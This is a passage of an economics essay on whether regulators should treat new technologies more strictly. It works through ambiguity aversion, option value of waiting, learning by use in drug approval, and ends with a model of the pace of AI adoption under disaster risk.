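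Bradley and Steele (2016) give a simple case of this failure in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the player learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is 1/2 however the marbles are divided, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Once the player knows the urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is a loss of 1, so a maxmin player declines the bet and gets nothing. This happens whichever urn the coin selected, so the player would pay up to 1 not to learn which it was.

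A regulator could be in the same position. Suppose two factories make the new technology from the two-period example. Units from one have an accident chance of 0% and units from the other 2%, but nobody knows which factory is which. A unit picked at random has an accident chance of exactly 1% and is worth 0.2 per period, so a maxmin regulator allows it. If an inspector then reads the factory's name on the label, the accident chance could be either 0% or 2%, the unit's worst-case value is −0.6, and the regulator refuses it. The regulator would refuse whichever name was on the label, although the name gives no information about which factory is safe. By its initial valuation, the regulator should give up as much as 0.2 in value to keep the label covered. A regulator using the smooth model with a curvature of 1 would behave the same way.

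Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts examples of this kind but not the verdict. On this view, the regulator's problem is that it cannot hold itself to its plan, not that it is averse to information as such. If it could bind itself to allow the unit whatever the label said, reading the label would do no harm, and a more informative label could only help. Siniscalchi points out that people with unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity cannot always both carry out their earlier plans and decide solely on what can still happen, so they have to give up some of one or the other. Siniscalchi does not consider this irrational, but agrees that people who fail to foresee their own reversals can make irrational choices, because they may end up with an option that is worse than another in every possible case.

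Sticking to the plan can also make a player's choice depend on money already spent. Suppose a player can pay $30 before the draw to add a $100 prize for yellow to whichever colour they later bet on. In the worst case, "black or yellow" minus the fee is worth $36.67 and a bet on red alone is worth $33.33, so a maxmin player pays. If the ball then turns out not to be yellow, a player who keeps to the plan bets on black. Another player, who declined because the fee was $40, bets on red. Both have the same evidence and the same remaining choice, but they bet differently only because one has already spent $30. Siniscalchi shares some of the misgivings about sticking to the plan.

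A public agency can bind itself more easily than a gambler can, for instance by publishing its approval criteria in advance. But it would struggle to justify leaving labels unread, or treating two identical products differently because of an old fee. These examples therefore count more against a maxmin agency than against a private person, especially if the agency also defends its strictness by saying it expects to learn more.

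Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability considered possible. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits doing so. The rule also does not require a novelty premium. Allowing the new version is better than refusing it in one case and worse in the other, so the regulator may do either. Nehring holds the related view that rational choice under ambiguity should aim for robustness, and that ambiguity aversion is only a "semi-rational" response.

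Ambiguity aversion is not the only reason someone might pay to avoid evidence. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even people who maximise expected utility can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information if they are unsure how they will revise their beliefs. Paying to avoid evidence therefore does not prove that a decision rule is faulty. In the factory example, however, the regulator makes no mistake in revising its beliefs, and the loss comes entirely from its attitude to ambiguity.

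Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's results as a sensible habit misapplied in the laboratory. Outside it, the person offering a bet often knows more than the person taking it, and may have fixed the odds. Similarly, a company with little evidence to show may have seen bad signs and stopped testing. A regulator that suspects this should be stricter because its mean estimate of the risk is higher, so the extra strictness is not a novelty premium.

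### From private preferences to public limits

Regulators already rely on people's preferences about risk when they use the value of a statistical life. A supporter of the premium can ask why they should respect what people will pay for safety but ignore what they will pay to avoid unknown odds. In their drinking-water surveys, Viscusi and colleagues answer that a payment should guide policy only if people would still offer it with full knowledge of the risk. Respondents asked about traces of medicines in tap water were not told that the doses are typically less than a thousandth of the smallest dose with a medical effect. An agency that knows this can tell people, and has no reason to tighten a limit because of their earlier alarm.

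Two further surveys give a rough idea of what uncertainty adds to these payments. In one, 2,797 people answered questions about bisphenol-A, a chemical in some plastic water bottles, and in the other, 812 people answered questions about the weedkiller atrazine in drinking water.

| Average yearly payment to eliminate the risk | Believe they are at risk | Not sure | Believe they are not at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
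| Bisphenol-A | $205 | $174 | $60 |
| Atrazine | $229 | $168 | $83 |

If "not sure" means an even chance of being at risk, simple averaging predicts payments of about $133 and $156. The unsure respondents would pay 31% and 8% more than that. The difference may reflect ambiguity aversion, but the respondents may also have thought they were more likely than not to be at risk.

The case for respecting ambiguity aversion is strongest when ambiguity remains after experts have shared everything they know. Even then, people differ in how averse they are, and a regulator usually has to set one limit for everyone. If most people are neutral towards ambiguity about losses, as Kocher and colleagues found, an ambiguity premium makes the majority give up benefits to satisfy a minority. The minority's preference still deserves some weight, but it supports a smaller premium than its members would choose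 for themselves.

### Many small risks and one large one

A state approves thousands of products, and if its errors are independent, they partly cancel out. Suppose 100 small technologies replace the new version in the two-period example. Each has a hundredth of the benefit and a hundredth of the harm, and each is equally likely to have an accident chance of 0% or 2%, independently of the others. Together they have a mean value of 0.2 per period, the same as the single large technology. The large technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous. The small ones' total expected harm exceeds their total benefit only if at least 63 of them are dangerous, which has a probability of about 0.6%. A smooth-model regulator with a curvature of 1 refuses the large technology but values the small ones at 0.197 in total, almost the full 0.2.

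The technologies have to be small as well as numerous. With 100 independent technologies of the original size, the possible losses grow along with the gains, and the same regulator would value the set at about −9. The errors also have to be independent. If all 100 small technologies rely on one untested component, they may be all safe or all dangerous, which recreates the original gamble. Bias in the testing method is just as harmful. If the true average accident chance is 1.5% instead of 1%, the 100 technologies are worth −0.2 in total, and approving more of them increases the loss. Averaging also does not help a maxmin regulator unless the regulator can rule out that all the technologies are dangerous.

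The fourth premise is therefore usually false for ordinary products whose errors are largely independent, and the case for a premium is weak even if people's aversion to ambiguity is reasonable. A single worldwide catastrophe is different because everyone is exposed to the same unknown probability, nobody outside the affected population can make up the loss, and there may be no later decisions in which better luck could offset it. The state then cannot dismiss the ambiguity by pointing to its other decisions, though the case for a premium still requires the other three premises.

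### Harms nobody has thought of

A regulator may have grounds for caution even if it has no preference for known odds. The calculations so far assume that it can list every possible outcome and is unsure only of the probabilities. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin have studied decision makers with bounded awareness, who have not thought of some possible outcomes. Such people cannot give a probability to a harm they cannot describe, but they can infer from past surprises that their list is probably incomplete. Grant and Quiggin use this reasoning to defend a form of the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb for avoiding actions that are likely to bring unpleasant surprises.

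Chlorofluorocarbons are an example of such a surprise. Chemists developed them as refrigerants around 1930 because, unlike the gases then in use, they were neither flammable nor very toxic. The chemists were right about both properties, but they had no reason to look for damage to the ozone layer, a danger that scientists identified only in 1974.

Even a small allowance for such surprises can change a decision. In the two-period example, an unforeseen accident that does 80 units of harm and has a 0.25% chance in each period adds an average of 0.2 units of harm per period, which cancels the entire net value of the new version. The established version needs a smaller allowance if long use has already revealed most of its surprises. A regulator that can estimate the allowance should add it to the mean estimate, which makes the stricter treatment consistent with the default. A regulator that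 can't estimate it can leave a margin below the limit as a rough substitute. The stricter treatment will look like a novelty premium to anyone who compares only the published estimates of known harms.

But new technologies also bring unforeseen benefits. Few people foresaw barcode scanners or laser eye surgery when physicists built the first laser in 1960. In the example, unforeseen benefits worth an average of 0.2 per period would exactly offset the unforeseen harm, and incomplete awareness would no longer favour caution.

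There are some reasons to expect the surprises to be worse than that on balance. Before they launch a product, companies have a stronger incentive to look for uses than for dangers, so more of the dangers may remain undiscovered. People can also expand the use of a technology when they discover a new benefit, whereas a harm may already have happened by the time they discover it. But if a regulator keeps a technology off the market, nobody discovers its unexpected benefits.

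The balance may therefore differ between fields, and past experience is the best evidence about it. A drug regulator can compare how many medicines were withdrawn because of unexpected side effects with how many turned out to treat other diseases. If a technology has no close precedents, its regulator has to choose which past technologies to compare it with, and that choice may largely determine the size of the allowance.

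## The value of waiting for information

A regulator can have good reason to delay a new technology even if it judges every option by expected value and does not mind ambiguity. If adoption is permanent and better information is coming, waiting lets the regulator use that information in its decision. Economists developed this argument in the 1970s to analyze decisions about whether to destroy natural areas.

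### Developing a wilderness

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their planner can develop a tract of wild land now, develop it later or leave it alone. Development is permanent, and the planner will learn more over time about how much the wild land will be worth. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces this unknown future value with its average. Arrow and Fisher showed that this understates the case for preserving the land, because preserving it lets the planner choose again with better information.

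In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, published the same year, Henry (1974) made a similar argument about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible decisions too often.

Neither result requires risk aversion. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) explains that an older concept, also called option value, does depend on it. Burton Weisbrod introduced this concept in 1964. It is the extra amount people would pay, beyond the expected benefit, to be sure that something stays available. Arrow and Fisher's planner cares only about the average outcome. Learning raises that average because the planner can develop the land if it turns out to be ordinary and keep it if it turns out to be precious.

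Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn from a remote mountain range in Mexico. The plant grows back every year and is immune to several major corn viruses, so breeders might use it to create a perennial crop. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any future benefit, and a 90% chance that developing it would. The average future benefit was $0.76 billion for preservation and $3.11 billion for development. The prospect of learning was still worth $328 million, so a planner should develop the land immediately only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million.

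### Deriving quasi-option value

The gain from learning can be derived with two periods and one unknown fact, θ (theta), such as a technology's accident chance. B₁(1) is the first-period net benefit of adopting the technology, and B₁(0) is the benefit of postponing it. B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) are the second-period benefits with and without the technology, and E is the average over the possible values of θ. A regulator that adopts now must keep the technology in both periods, so the three plans are worth:

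Adopt now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Wait without learning: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Wait and learn θ: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Quasi-option value is the third quantity minus the second:

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The first term is the average result of making the best choice for each value of θ, and the second is the result of making the best single choice for all values. A regulator that knows θ can ignore it and make that single choice, so quasi-option value is never negative.

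In the two-period example, suppose that adopting the new version commits the regulator for both periods. Suppose also that the regulator can learn by waiting, meaning that it will find out during the first period whether the accident chance is 0% or 2%, even if no one uses the technology.

If the regulator adopts now, it gets an average of 0.2 in each period, or 0.4 in total. If it waits and learns nothing, it adopts in the second period and gets an average of 0.2. If it waits and learns the truth, it gets 1 by adopting the safe kind or 0 by refusing the dangerous kind, an average of 0.5. Quasi-option value is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, the gain from avoiding a loss of 0.6 half the time.

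The regulator should therefore postpone the new version, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. It should adopt the established version immediately, because its chance of an accident is already known and waiting would only lose a period of benefits. This difference in treatment is a novelty premium.

The result depends on adoption being irreversible. If the regulator could withdraw the technology after the first period, and the information came anyway, adopting now would be worth 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, more than waiting.

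Arrow and Fisher saw quasi-option value as a correction for planners who ignore the prospect of learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a hypothetical tax on development. A regulator that ignored learning would compare 0.4 for adopting with 0.2 for waiting. A tax of 0.3 on adoption lowers the value of adopting to 0.1, so the regulator correctly waits. A regulator that already accounts for learning should not add the tax, because that would count the gain from learning twice.

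### Real option value and the cost of waiting

Quasi-option value assumes postponement, so it leaves out the first-period benefits that the regulator gives up by waiting, which are worth 0.2 on average. The net gain from being able to postpone, called the real option value, is therefore 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this second concept well known in their work on business investment. They compared an investment opportunity to a financial call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Their standard example, as reworked in *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. From next year the price will permanently be either $100 or $300, with equal probability.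 The interest rate is 10%.

If the firm builds the factory now, its expected profit is $600. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $773 in today's money.

| | Widget factory | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | $600 | 0.4 |
| Wait without learning | $545 | 0.2 |
| Wait and learn | $773 | 0.5 |
| Quasi-option value | $227 | 0.3 |
| Cost of waiting | $55 | 0.2 |
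| Real option value | $173 | 0.1 |

(The dollar figures are rounded separately.)

Economists have often confused the two values. Fisher argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that his argument rested partly on a faulty inequality and that the values coincide only in special cases. Fisher then accepted this. Hanemann had already shown in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the two-period example, a regulator that is free to adopt now gains only 0.1 from the prospect of learning, which raises the value of its best plan from 0.4 to 0.5.

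Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a general formula for the real option value:

max{adopt now, wait and learn} − max{adopt now, never adopt}

The real option value is never negative, because nobody has to use an option to postpone. When early adoption is valuable enough, the real option value falls to zero, but the quasi-option value may not. Suppose adopting early brought an extra 0.2 in the first period. Adopting now would then be worth 0.6 and waiting would still be worth 0.5, so the regulator should adopt now, even though the quasi-option value would remain 0.3. An agency that defends a delay by citing only what it expects to learn has left out the benefits of adopting early. Arrow and Fisher claimed that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a step, which planners must then weigh against the costs as usual. They did not claim that irreversible steps are always wrong.

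The same reasoning counts against a permanent ban. Suppose the new version's accident chance were equally likely to be 0% or 3%. Its expected value would be −0.2 per period, so a regulator who had to either approve it now or ban it forever should ban it. But waiting and learning would still be worth 0.5, because the technology may turn out to be safe. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, similarly shows that waiting is better than promising to preserve a forest forever, provided that farming would be the better use if the forest proved to have little value.

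### How likely the information must be

Delay does not always produce an answer. Let *q* be the probability that waiting one period settles whether the new version is safe. If it does not, the regulator adopts in the second period with the same beliefs as before. Waiting is then worth

0.5*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.3*q*

Waiting is worth at least as much as adopting now, which has a value of 0.4, if *q* is at least two thirds. If the regulator values second-period benefits 10% less than first-period ones, *q* has to be at least 74%.

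For a longer-lived technology, a much smaller chance of learning is enough to justify waiting, because waiting still loses only one period of benefits but a mistaken commitment lasts longer. Suppose the new version would be useful for ten periods before being replaced, and that adoption committed the regulator for all ten. Adopting now would be worth 2. Waiting one period would be worth 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 with learning and 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 without it. Waiting without learning still loses 0.2, but the quasi-option value has risen to 4.5 − 1.8 = 2.7, so the chance of learning, *q*, needs to be only 0.2 ÷ 2.7, or about 7%.

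A regulator that expects to learn more should also require a lower mean estimate of the accident chance to adopt the technology immediately. The table again uses the assumption that the accident chance is equally likely to be zero or twice the mean.

| Chance that one period of waiting settles the question | Limit for a two-period technology | Limit for a ten-period technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
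| 25% | 1.13% | 0.82% |
| 50% | 1.04% | 0.74% |
| 100% | 0.94% | 0.69% |

With two periods, even a certainty of learning would not quite justify a limit of 0.9% on the mean risk of new technologies, but with ten periods, a modest chance of learning would justify a stricter limit. As the technology's useful life grows, the limit approaches 0.625%, the same as under the maxmin rule, even though this regulator is not averse to ambiguity.

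The premium for waiting is temporary, unlike a premium for ambiguity aversion. It ends when the information arrives, and sometimes earlier. Suppose each period of waiting has a 20% chance of settling the question, and the absence of news is not evidence of safety or danger. If the technology has ten periods of useful life left, the regulator should wait. If it has still learned nothing after six periods, it should adopt the technology, because the four remaining periods are too few to justify losing another. An agency that relies on the value of waiting should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn and roughly when it would stop waiting.

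### Information that would not change the decision

Learning has value only if some possible result would lead the regulator to act differently. Suppose the new version's accident chance were either 0.8% or 1.2%. The mean would still be 1% and the regulator would still not know the true figure, but both possibilities are below the break-even chance of 1.25%. The regulator would adopt in either case, so the quasi-option value would be zero and delay would only lose a period of benefits.

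The same applies to weak tests. Suppose a test takes one period and correctly identifies the technology as safe or dangerous with probability *a*. The regulator should still adopt after a "dangerous" result unless that result raises the chance that the technology is dangerous above 62.5%. If *a* is 60%, the result can never raise it that far, so the test is worthless. If *a* is 80%, the test could change the decision, but waiting for it would be worth 0.34, less than the 0.4 from adopting now. Waiting is at least as good as adopting now if *a* is at least 87.5%, or about 65% for the ten-period technology.

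Graham-Tomasi notes that the prospect of better research on tropical forests should lead to more conservation now, even though the research might show that the forests are worth less than people think. Similarly, a realistic chance that the evidence will go against a technology is enough to give a regulator reason to wait, even if the regulator doesn't expect that result.

Fisher and Hanemann point out that somebody usually has to pay for research to get information, and that the research is not worth doing if it costs more than the information is worth. In the two-period example, a study that cost more than 0.1 would cancel the net gain from waiting. For the ten-period technology, a study certain to settle the question would be worth up to 2.5. A moratorium without a research programme may therefore impose a cost without any benefit. The case for delay also assumes that researchers can find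 the answer without anyone adopting the technology. If only adoption can reveal it, the prospect of learning is a reason for some adoption.

There is little evidence on the size of quasi-option value in real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at more than 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up. The value of waiting counted against an environmental measure in this case, because people would be committing to the clean-up.

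### Waiting to make a technology safer

A delay can also give engineers time to reduce the danger, which is a separate benefit from learning how large it is. Suppose one period of work would cut the established version's known accident chance from 1% to 0.5%, and nobody could add the improvement after adoption. Adopting now would be worth 0.4 and waiting would be worth 1 − 0.005 × 80 = 0.6, so the regulator should wait even though it would learn nothing. In this example, waiting is better if the work brings the accident chance below 0.75%.

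This benefit does not depend on ambiguity, so it can justify delaying an old technology as well as a new one. It favours stricter treatment of new technologies only if their designs are improving faster than those of old ones. The benefit also disappears if engineers can improve the technology while people are using it. If they could fit the improvement to the established version after one period of use, adopting now would be worth 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

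Safety work can even make information less valuable. If one period of engineering halved the new version's accident chance, to either 0% or 1%, the technology would be worth adopting in both cases, with a value of 1 or 0.2. Waiting would be worth 0.6 on average, and none of that would come from learning which case was true.

The two reasons for delay therefore require different evidence. An agency waiting to learn has to show that a study could distinguish a safe technology from a dangerous one. If it is waiting for a safer design, it has to show that somebody is working on the design and that the design will be difficult to add later. Nobody can check either claim if the agency says only that it needs "more time".

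### Waiting and ambiguity aversion together

Ambiguity aversion and the value of waiting both seem to favour caution, and in the two-period example ambiguity aversion strengthens the case for waiting. A regulator using the smooth ambiguity model with a curvature of 0.5 values adopting now at −0.18 and waiting to learn at about 0.44. The advantage of waiting is therefore 0.62, compared with 0.1 for a regulator using expected value.

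A maxmin regulator also refuses to adopt now, because the worst case is −1.2. But it places no value on learning, because in its worst case the technology is dangerous and the information would not change its decision to refuse. It waits because it fears adoption, and is indifferent between waiting and a permanent ban.

*Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors* (Riedel, 2009) develops a general theory of when a maxmin decision maker should stop waiting and act. An earlier version, *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (2007), shows that such a person acts at the same time as someone who maximises expected value using a particular worst-case probability. This holds only if the person's later choices match their earlier plans, and, as with the bets on urns, they may not.

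Riedel gives an example in which something moves up or down twice. The chance of an upward move is either 1/3 both times or 2/3 both times. A person who waits for both moves receives 6 if they go in opposite directions and nothing otherwise. The chance of opposite moves is 4/9 in either case, so the expected value of waiting to the end is 2.67. But after an upward move, the chance that the next move is downward could be as low as 1/3. Waiting is then worth 2 in the worst case, so the person accepts an offer of 3 to stop. Someone who foresees this change of mind values waiting at 2.33 from the start, and would take 2.5 immediately.

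Ambiguity aversion can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on whether using the worst-case probability does more to lower the value of acting now or the value of waiting. Nishimura and Ozaki's *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002; final version 2007) describes a case in which it lengthens the wait. A firm with a patent must decide when to build a factory that will be profitable in a boom but not in a slump. If it builds now, it will own the factory in either case, whereas waiting lets it build in a boom and avoid building in a slump. Greater ambiguity about the chance of a boom lowers the value of building now more than it lowers the value of waiting, so the firm is more likely to wait.

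Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, show that the effect reverses if acting settles the payoff and only waiting is ambiguous. In their example, an investor can pay 145 for a project worth 150, for a certain gain of 5. Next period the project's value will either rise to 225, for a gain of 80, or fall so far that the project is not worth buying. The investor discounts heavily, so a gain of 80 next period is worth 16 now. If the chance of a rise is 1/2, waiting is worth 8, so the investor waits. If the chance could be either 1/2 or 1/4, a maxmin investor uses 1/4, values waiting at 4 and invests immediately.

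They find a similar pattern when a firm decides whether to close. Ambiguity about future profits makes it close sooner, while ambiguity about what it could earn elsewhere makes it stay open longer. By the same logic, an ambiguity-averse regulator would be quick to withdraw a product with unclear dangers if the replacement were well understood, and slow to do so if the replacement's dangers were just as unclear.

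The two reasons for a novelty premium can therefore conflict. Suppose a site has room for only one plant, and the choice of design is permanent. The regulator can approve the established version now, which yields a known 0.4 over two periods. Or it can leave the site empty for one period, learn whether the new version is safe, and then approve the better design. Waiting yields 1 if the new version is safe. If it is dangerous, the regulator approves the established version, and waiting yields 0.2. The average is 0.6, so a regulator that maximizes expected value waits.

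A maxmin regulator considers only the 0.2 and approves the established version at once. A regulator using the smooth model does the same if the model's curvature is above about 3. Aversion to ambiguity leads both to make an irreversible choice one period before they could have learned whether it was right.

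## When learning requires using the technology

If a technology's dangers can be discovered only by using it, the chance to learn is a reason to start. A regulator that can stop the use later should then be more lenient with a technology whose risk is ambiguous than with one whose risk is known, when the mean estimates are the same.

In the two-period example, suppose the regulator can withdraw the new version after the first period, and one period of use reveals whether its accident chance is 0% or 2%. The new version is worth 0.2 in the first period and an average of 0.5 in the second, when the regulator keeps it only if it is safe. The total is 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the established version, about which the regulator has nothing left to learn.

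The regulator should also set a looser limit for the new version. If the accident chance is equally likely to be zero or twice the mean *m*, allowing the technology is worth 1 − 80*m* in the first period and 0.5 in the second. The total is positive if *m* is below 1.875%, while the limit for an established technology is 1.25%. The novelty premium is therefore −0.625 percentage points. If the technology would be useful for ten periods, the limit on *m* rises to almost 6.9%.

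### How much a period of use reveals

These figures assume that one period of use settles the question. Let *s* be the chance that a period of use exposes a dangerous version. The new version is dangerous half the time, and withdrawing it saves 0.6, so its value over two periods is

0.4 + 0.5 × *s* × 0.6 = 0.4 + 0.3*s*

If an accident is the only signal, *s* is 2% and the value is about 0.41, almost the same as for the established version. A period without an accident is nearly as likely with the dangerous kind (98%) as with the safe kind (100%), so it lowers the chance that the version is dangerous only from 50% to 0.98/1.98, or 49.5%. Even over ten periods, a regulator that withdraws the technology after its first accident gains only about 0.26 from learning, compared with 2.7 if it learned the truth after one period.

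| What the regulator can learn in the first period | Can it withdraw the technology? | Highest mean accident chance tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes or no | 1.25% |
| The truth, by waiting | No | 0.94% |
| The truth, by use | Yes | 1.88% |
| Only whether an accident happens during use | Yes | 1.26% |

People learn more from using a technology if accidents have visible precursors. If the dangerous kind had a 20% chance per period of a near miss that never happens with the safe kind, the new version would be worth 0.46. People also learn more if the technology consists of many separate units. Suppose 100 small plants of the same design replace one large plant, each with a hundredth of the benefit and harm. If the design is dangerous, the chance of at least one accident in the first period is 87%, and the first accident does a hundredth of the harm of one at the large plant. With the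 small plants, the new version is worth 0.66.

Learning by use suits products that harm people one at a time, such as medicines and cars. It does little for a technology whose typical accident is a single catastrophe, because there is no harm to learn from until the catastrophe has happened.

### The case for preferring ambiguous drugs

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration avoids drugs with ambiguous risks when it should prefer them to well-understood drugs with the same expected risk. They accept that ambiguity makes no difference to a final decision, but their argument concerns decisions that a doctor or regulator can revise.

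Their simplest example is a patient who needs treatment in two periods. An old treatment has a known 50% chance of making the patient healthy each time, so it gives one healthy period on average. The success rate of a new treatment could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every rate equally plausible, so its chance of working the first time is also 50%. If it works, the chance that it will work again rises to 2/3, and the patient stays with it. If it fails, that chance falls to 1/3, and the patient switches to the old treatment. Starting with the new treatment gives

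0.5 × (1 + 2/3) + 0.5 × (0 + 1/2) ≈ 1.08

healthy periods, 8% more than the old treatment. The advantage depends on how much one result changes the patient's beliefs. If the 50% estimate rested on the equivalent of 200 earlier cases, one more success would raise it only to 50.2%, and the advantage would almost disappear.

Another of their examples shows how withdrawing a drug can reduce patients' risk. The chance of a side effect could be 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1%, with a mean estimate of 1%. The agency will withdraw the drug if the true figure is 5% or more, which has a one in ten chance. Otherwise, patients go on using a drug whose average risk is about 0.28%. Patients using a drug with a known risk of exactly 1% would face that risk indefinitely.

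Drug trials can miss rare side effects that appear once many more people use the drug. The final stage of testing in the United States involves from several hundred to 3,000 patients. If a side effect occurs in one person in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has a 26% chance of producing at least one case, while a million users would have about 100 cases. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a count of 548 new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved between 1975 and 1999. Of these, 45 received the agency's most serious type of warning after approval, and 16 were withdrawn from the market. They consider withdrawals a sign of healthy regulation, and think that an agency whose approved drugs almost never turn out badly is refusing too many good ones.

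Officials and companies have reasons to prefer a known risk to an uncertain one. In a survey by Viscusi, 91 American state judges imagined running a drug company that had to choose between two drugs used in medical scans. The old one was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but scientists' estimates ranged from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% of the judges chose the old one, mostly because they expected lawsuits if a patient died from a drug with uncertain risks. Choosing a known risk also spares a regulator the embarrassment of approving a drug and later withdrawing it. When Viscusi and Zeckhauser trained agency officials in decision analysis, the officials worried most about being responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects.

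Their argument works only if the agency acts on what it learns, and they admit that agencies often don't. Agencies dislike admitting mistakes, and patients who already take a drug may want to keep taking it. The diabetes drug Avandia stayed on the American market after it had left the European one, despite considerable evidence linking it to heart attacks. In the two-period example, if the regulator had only a 50% chance of withdrawing a version it knew to be dangerous, the new version's value would fall from 0.7 to 0.55.

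Learning by use also makes earlier users worse off for the benefit of later ones. Suppose an old drug scores 70 on a scale that combines safety and effectiveness, and a new one is equally likely to score 58 or 80. The first patient to try the new drug can expect 69, slightly less than with the old drug. The second patient can then choose the better drug and expect 75. The two patients do better on average than if both took the old drug, but medical ethics forbids a doctor to give the first patient the drug with the lower expected score.

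Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept this constraint, requiring that early users benefit in expectation. In the two-period example, the constraint rules out the looser limit of 1.875%, because a risk above 1.25% brings an expected loss in the first period. If the first-period users are different people from those who benefit later, the limit is 1.25% for both new and established technologies. The regulator may still prefer a new technology to an established one if both meet the limit.

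### Why the gain shrinks as the harm grows

Randall replied that people may value the chance to learn, but never value ambiguity itself, except perhaps when they are desperate. In his example, a player draws ten balls from an urn of red and yellow balls, replacing each one, and wins $10 for every yellow ball. If half the balls are yellow, the game is worth $50 on average. If the share of yellow balls is unknown but averages one half, the game is still worth $50, as long as the player has to keep the same urn. It is worth more only if the player can try a few draws and then exchange a poor urn for another. A player who dislikes ambiguity would rather exchange a poor urn for one with known contents than for another unknown one, and a player who dislikes ambiguity enough would avoid unknown urns altogether.

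The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, because Viscusi and Zeckhauser also rely on learning to make ambiguity valuable. But in one of their examples, ambiguity helps even without switching. A patient who survives two rounds of treatment is certain to live through a third period. The expected number of periods lived is 1 if each round has a known 50% survival chance, and 1.17 if the survival chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The chance of surviving both rounds is the average of the squared survival chance, which is 1/4 for the known treatment and 1/3 for the unknown one. This effect does not arise in Randall's urn example because a bad draw does not end the game.

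At low risks, however, the effect is negligible. If an accident in the two-period example ended everything, the chance of surviving both periods would be 98.01% with the established version and 98.02% with the new one.

Randall's point that a large penalty can make experimenting unwise is more damaging to the case for learning by use. He describes a thought experiment by Eric Nævdal and Michael Oppenheimer in which someone earns money for each step taken blindfolded towards a cliff, without knowing how far away it is. Under some plausible assumptions, it is best to take no steps. Randall finds the same pattern for a farmer who earns more by cultivating more land but pays a penalty for crossing an unmarked boundary. If the boundary stays in the same place each year, the farmer may do best to accept a small penalty to find it. As the penalty grows, the farmer probes less, and eventually not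 at all.

The same happens in the two-period example. If an accident does *H* units of harm, and one period of use reveals the truth, trying the new version is worth

(1 − 0.01*H*) + 0.5

The 0.5 is the average second-period benefit from finding out that the technology is safe, and it does not grow with the harm. Trying the new version is worth 0.7 when *H* is 80 and 0 when *H* is 150. Trying it when *H* is 1,000 would mean accepting an expected loss of 9 in the first period for an expected gain of 0.5 in the second. A longer useful life raises the gain, but only in proportion to the number of periods.

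Randall also asks who should experiment. What one patient learns about a drug is useful to everybody, so organised testing before release is likely to be better than leaving patients to find out for themselves. Patients also differ, and each may benefit from trying several drugs to find the one that suits them. Randall takes this as a reason to approve a range of safe drugs, not to relax the standard of safety.

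### Whether time or adoption teaches

Economists studying AI have reached opposite conclusions about how fast society should adopt it, largely because they assume different ways of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. A disaster may be coming. If it comes, the new technology damages every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old one.

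A planner with no aversion to risk should let a sector adopt the new technology when

extra output now > (chance of a disaster now) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (discounted loss if stuck)

Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming, so adoption starts slowly and spreads to the more dangerous sectors last. In a numerical example from the working-paper version (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023), the planner initially sees a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. That chance falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3% after 40. If a disaster happened, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output.

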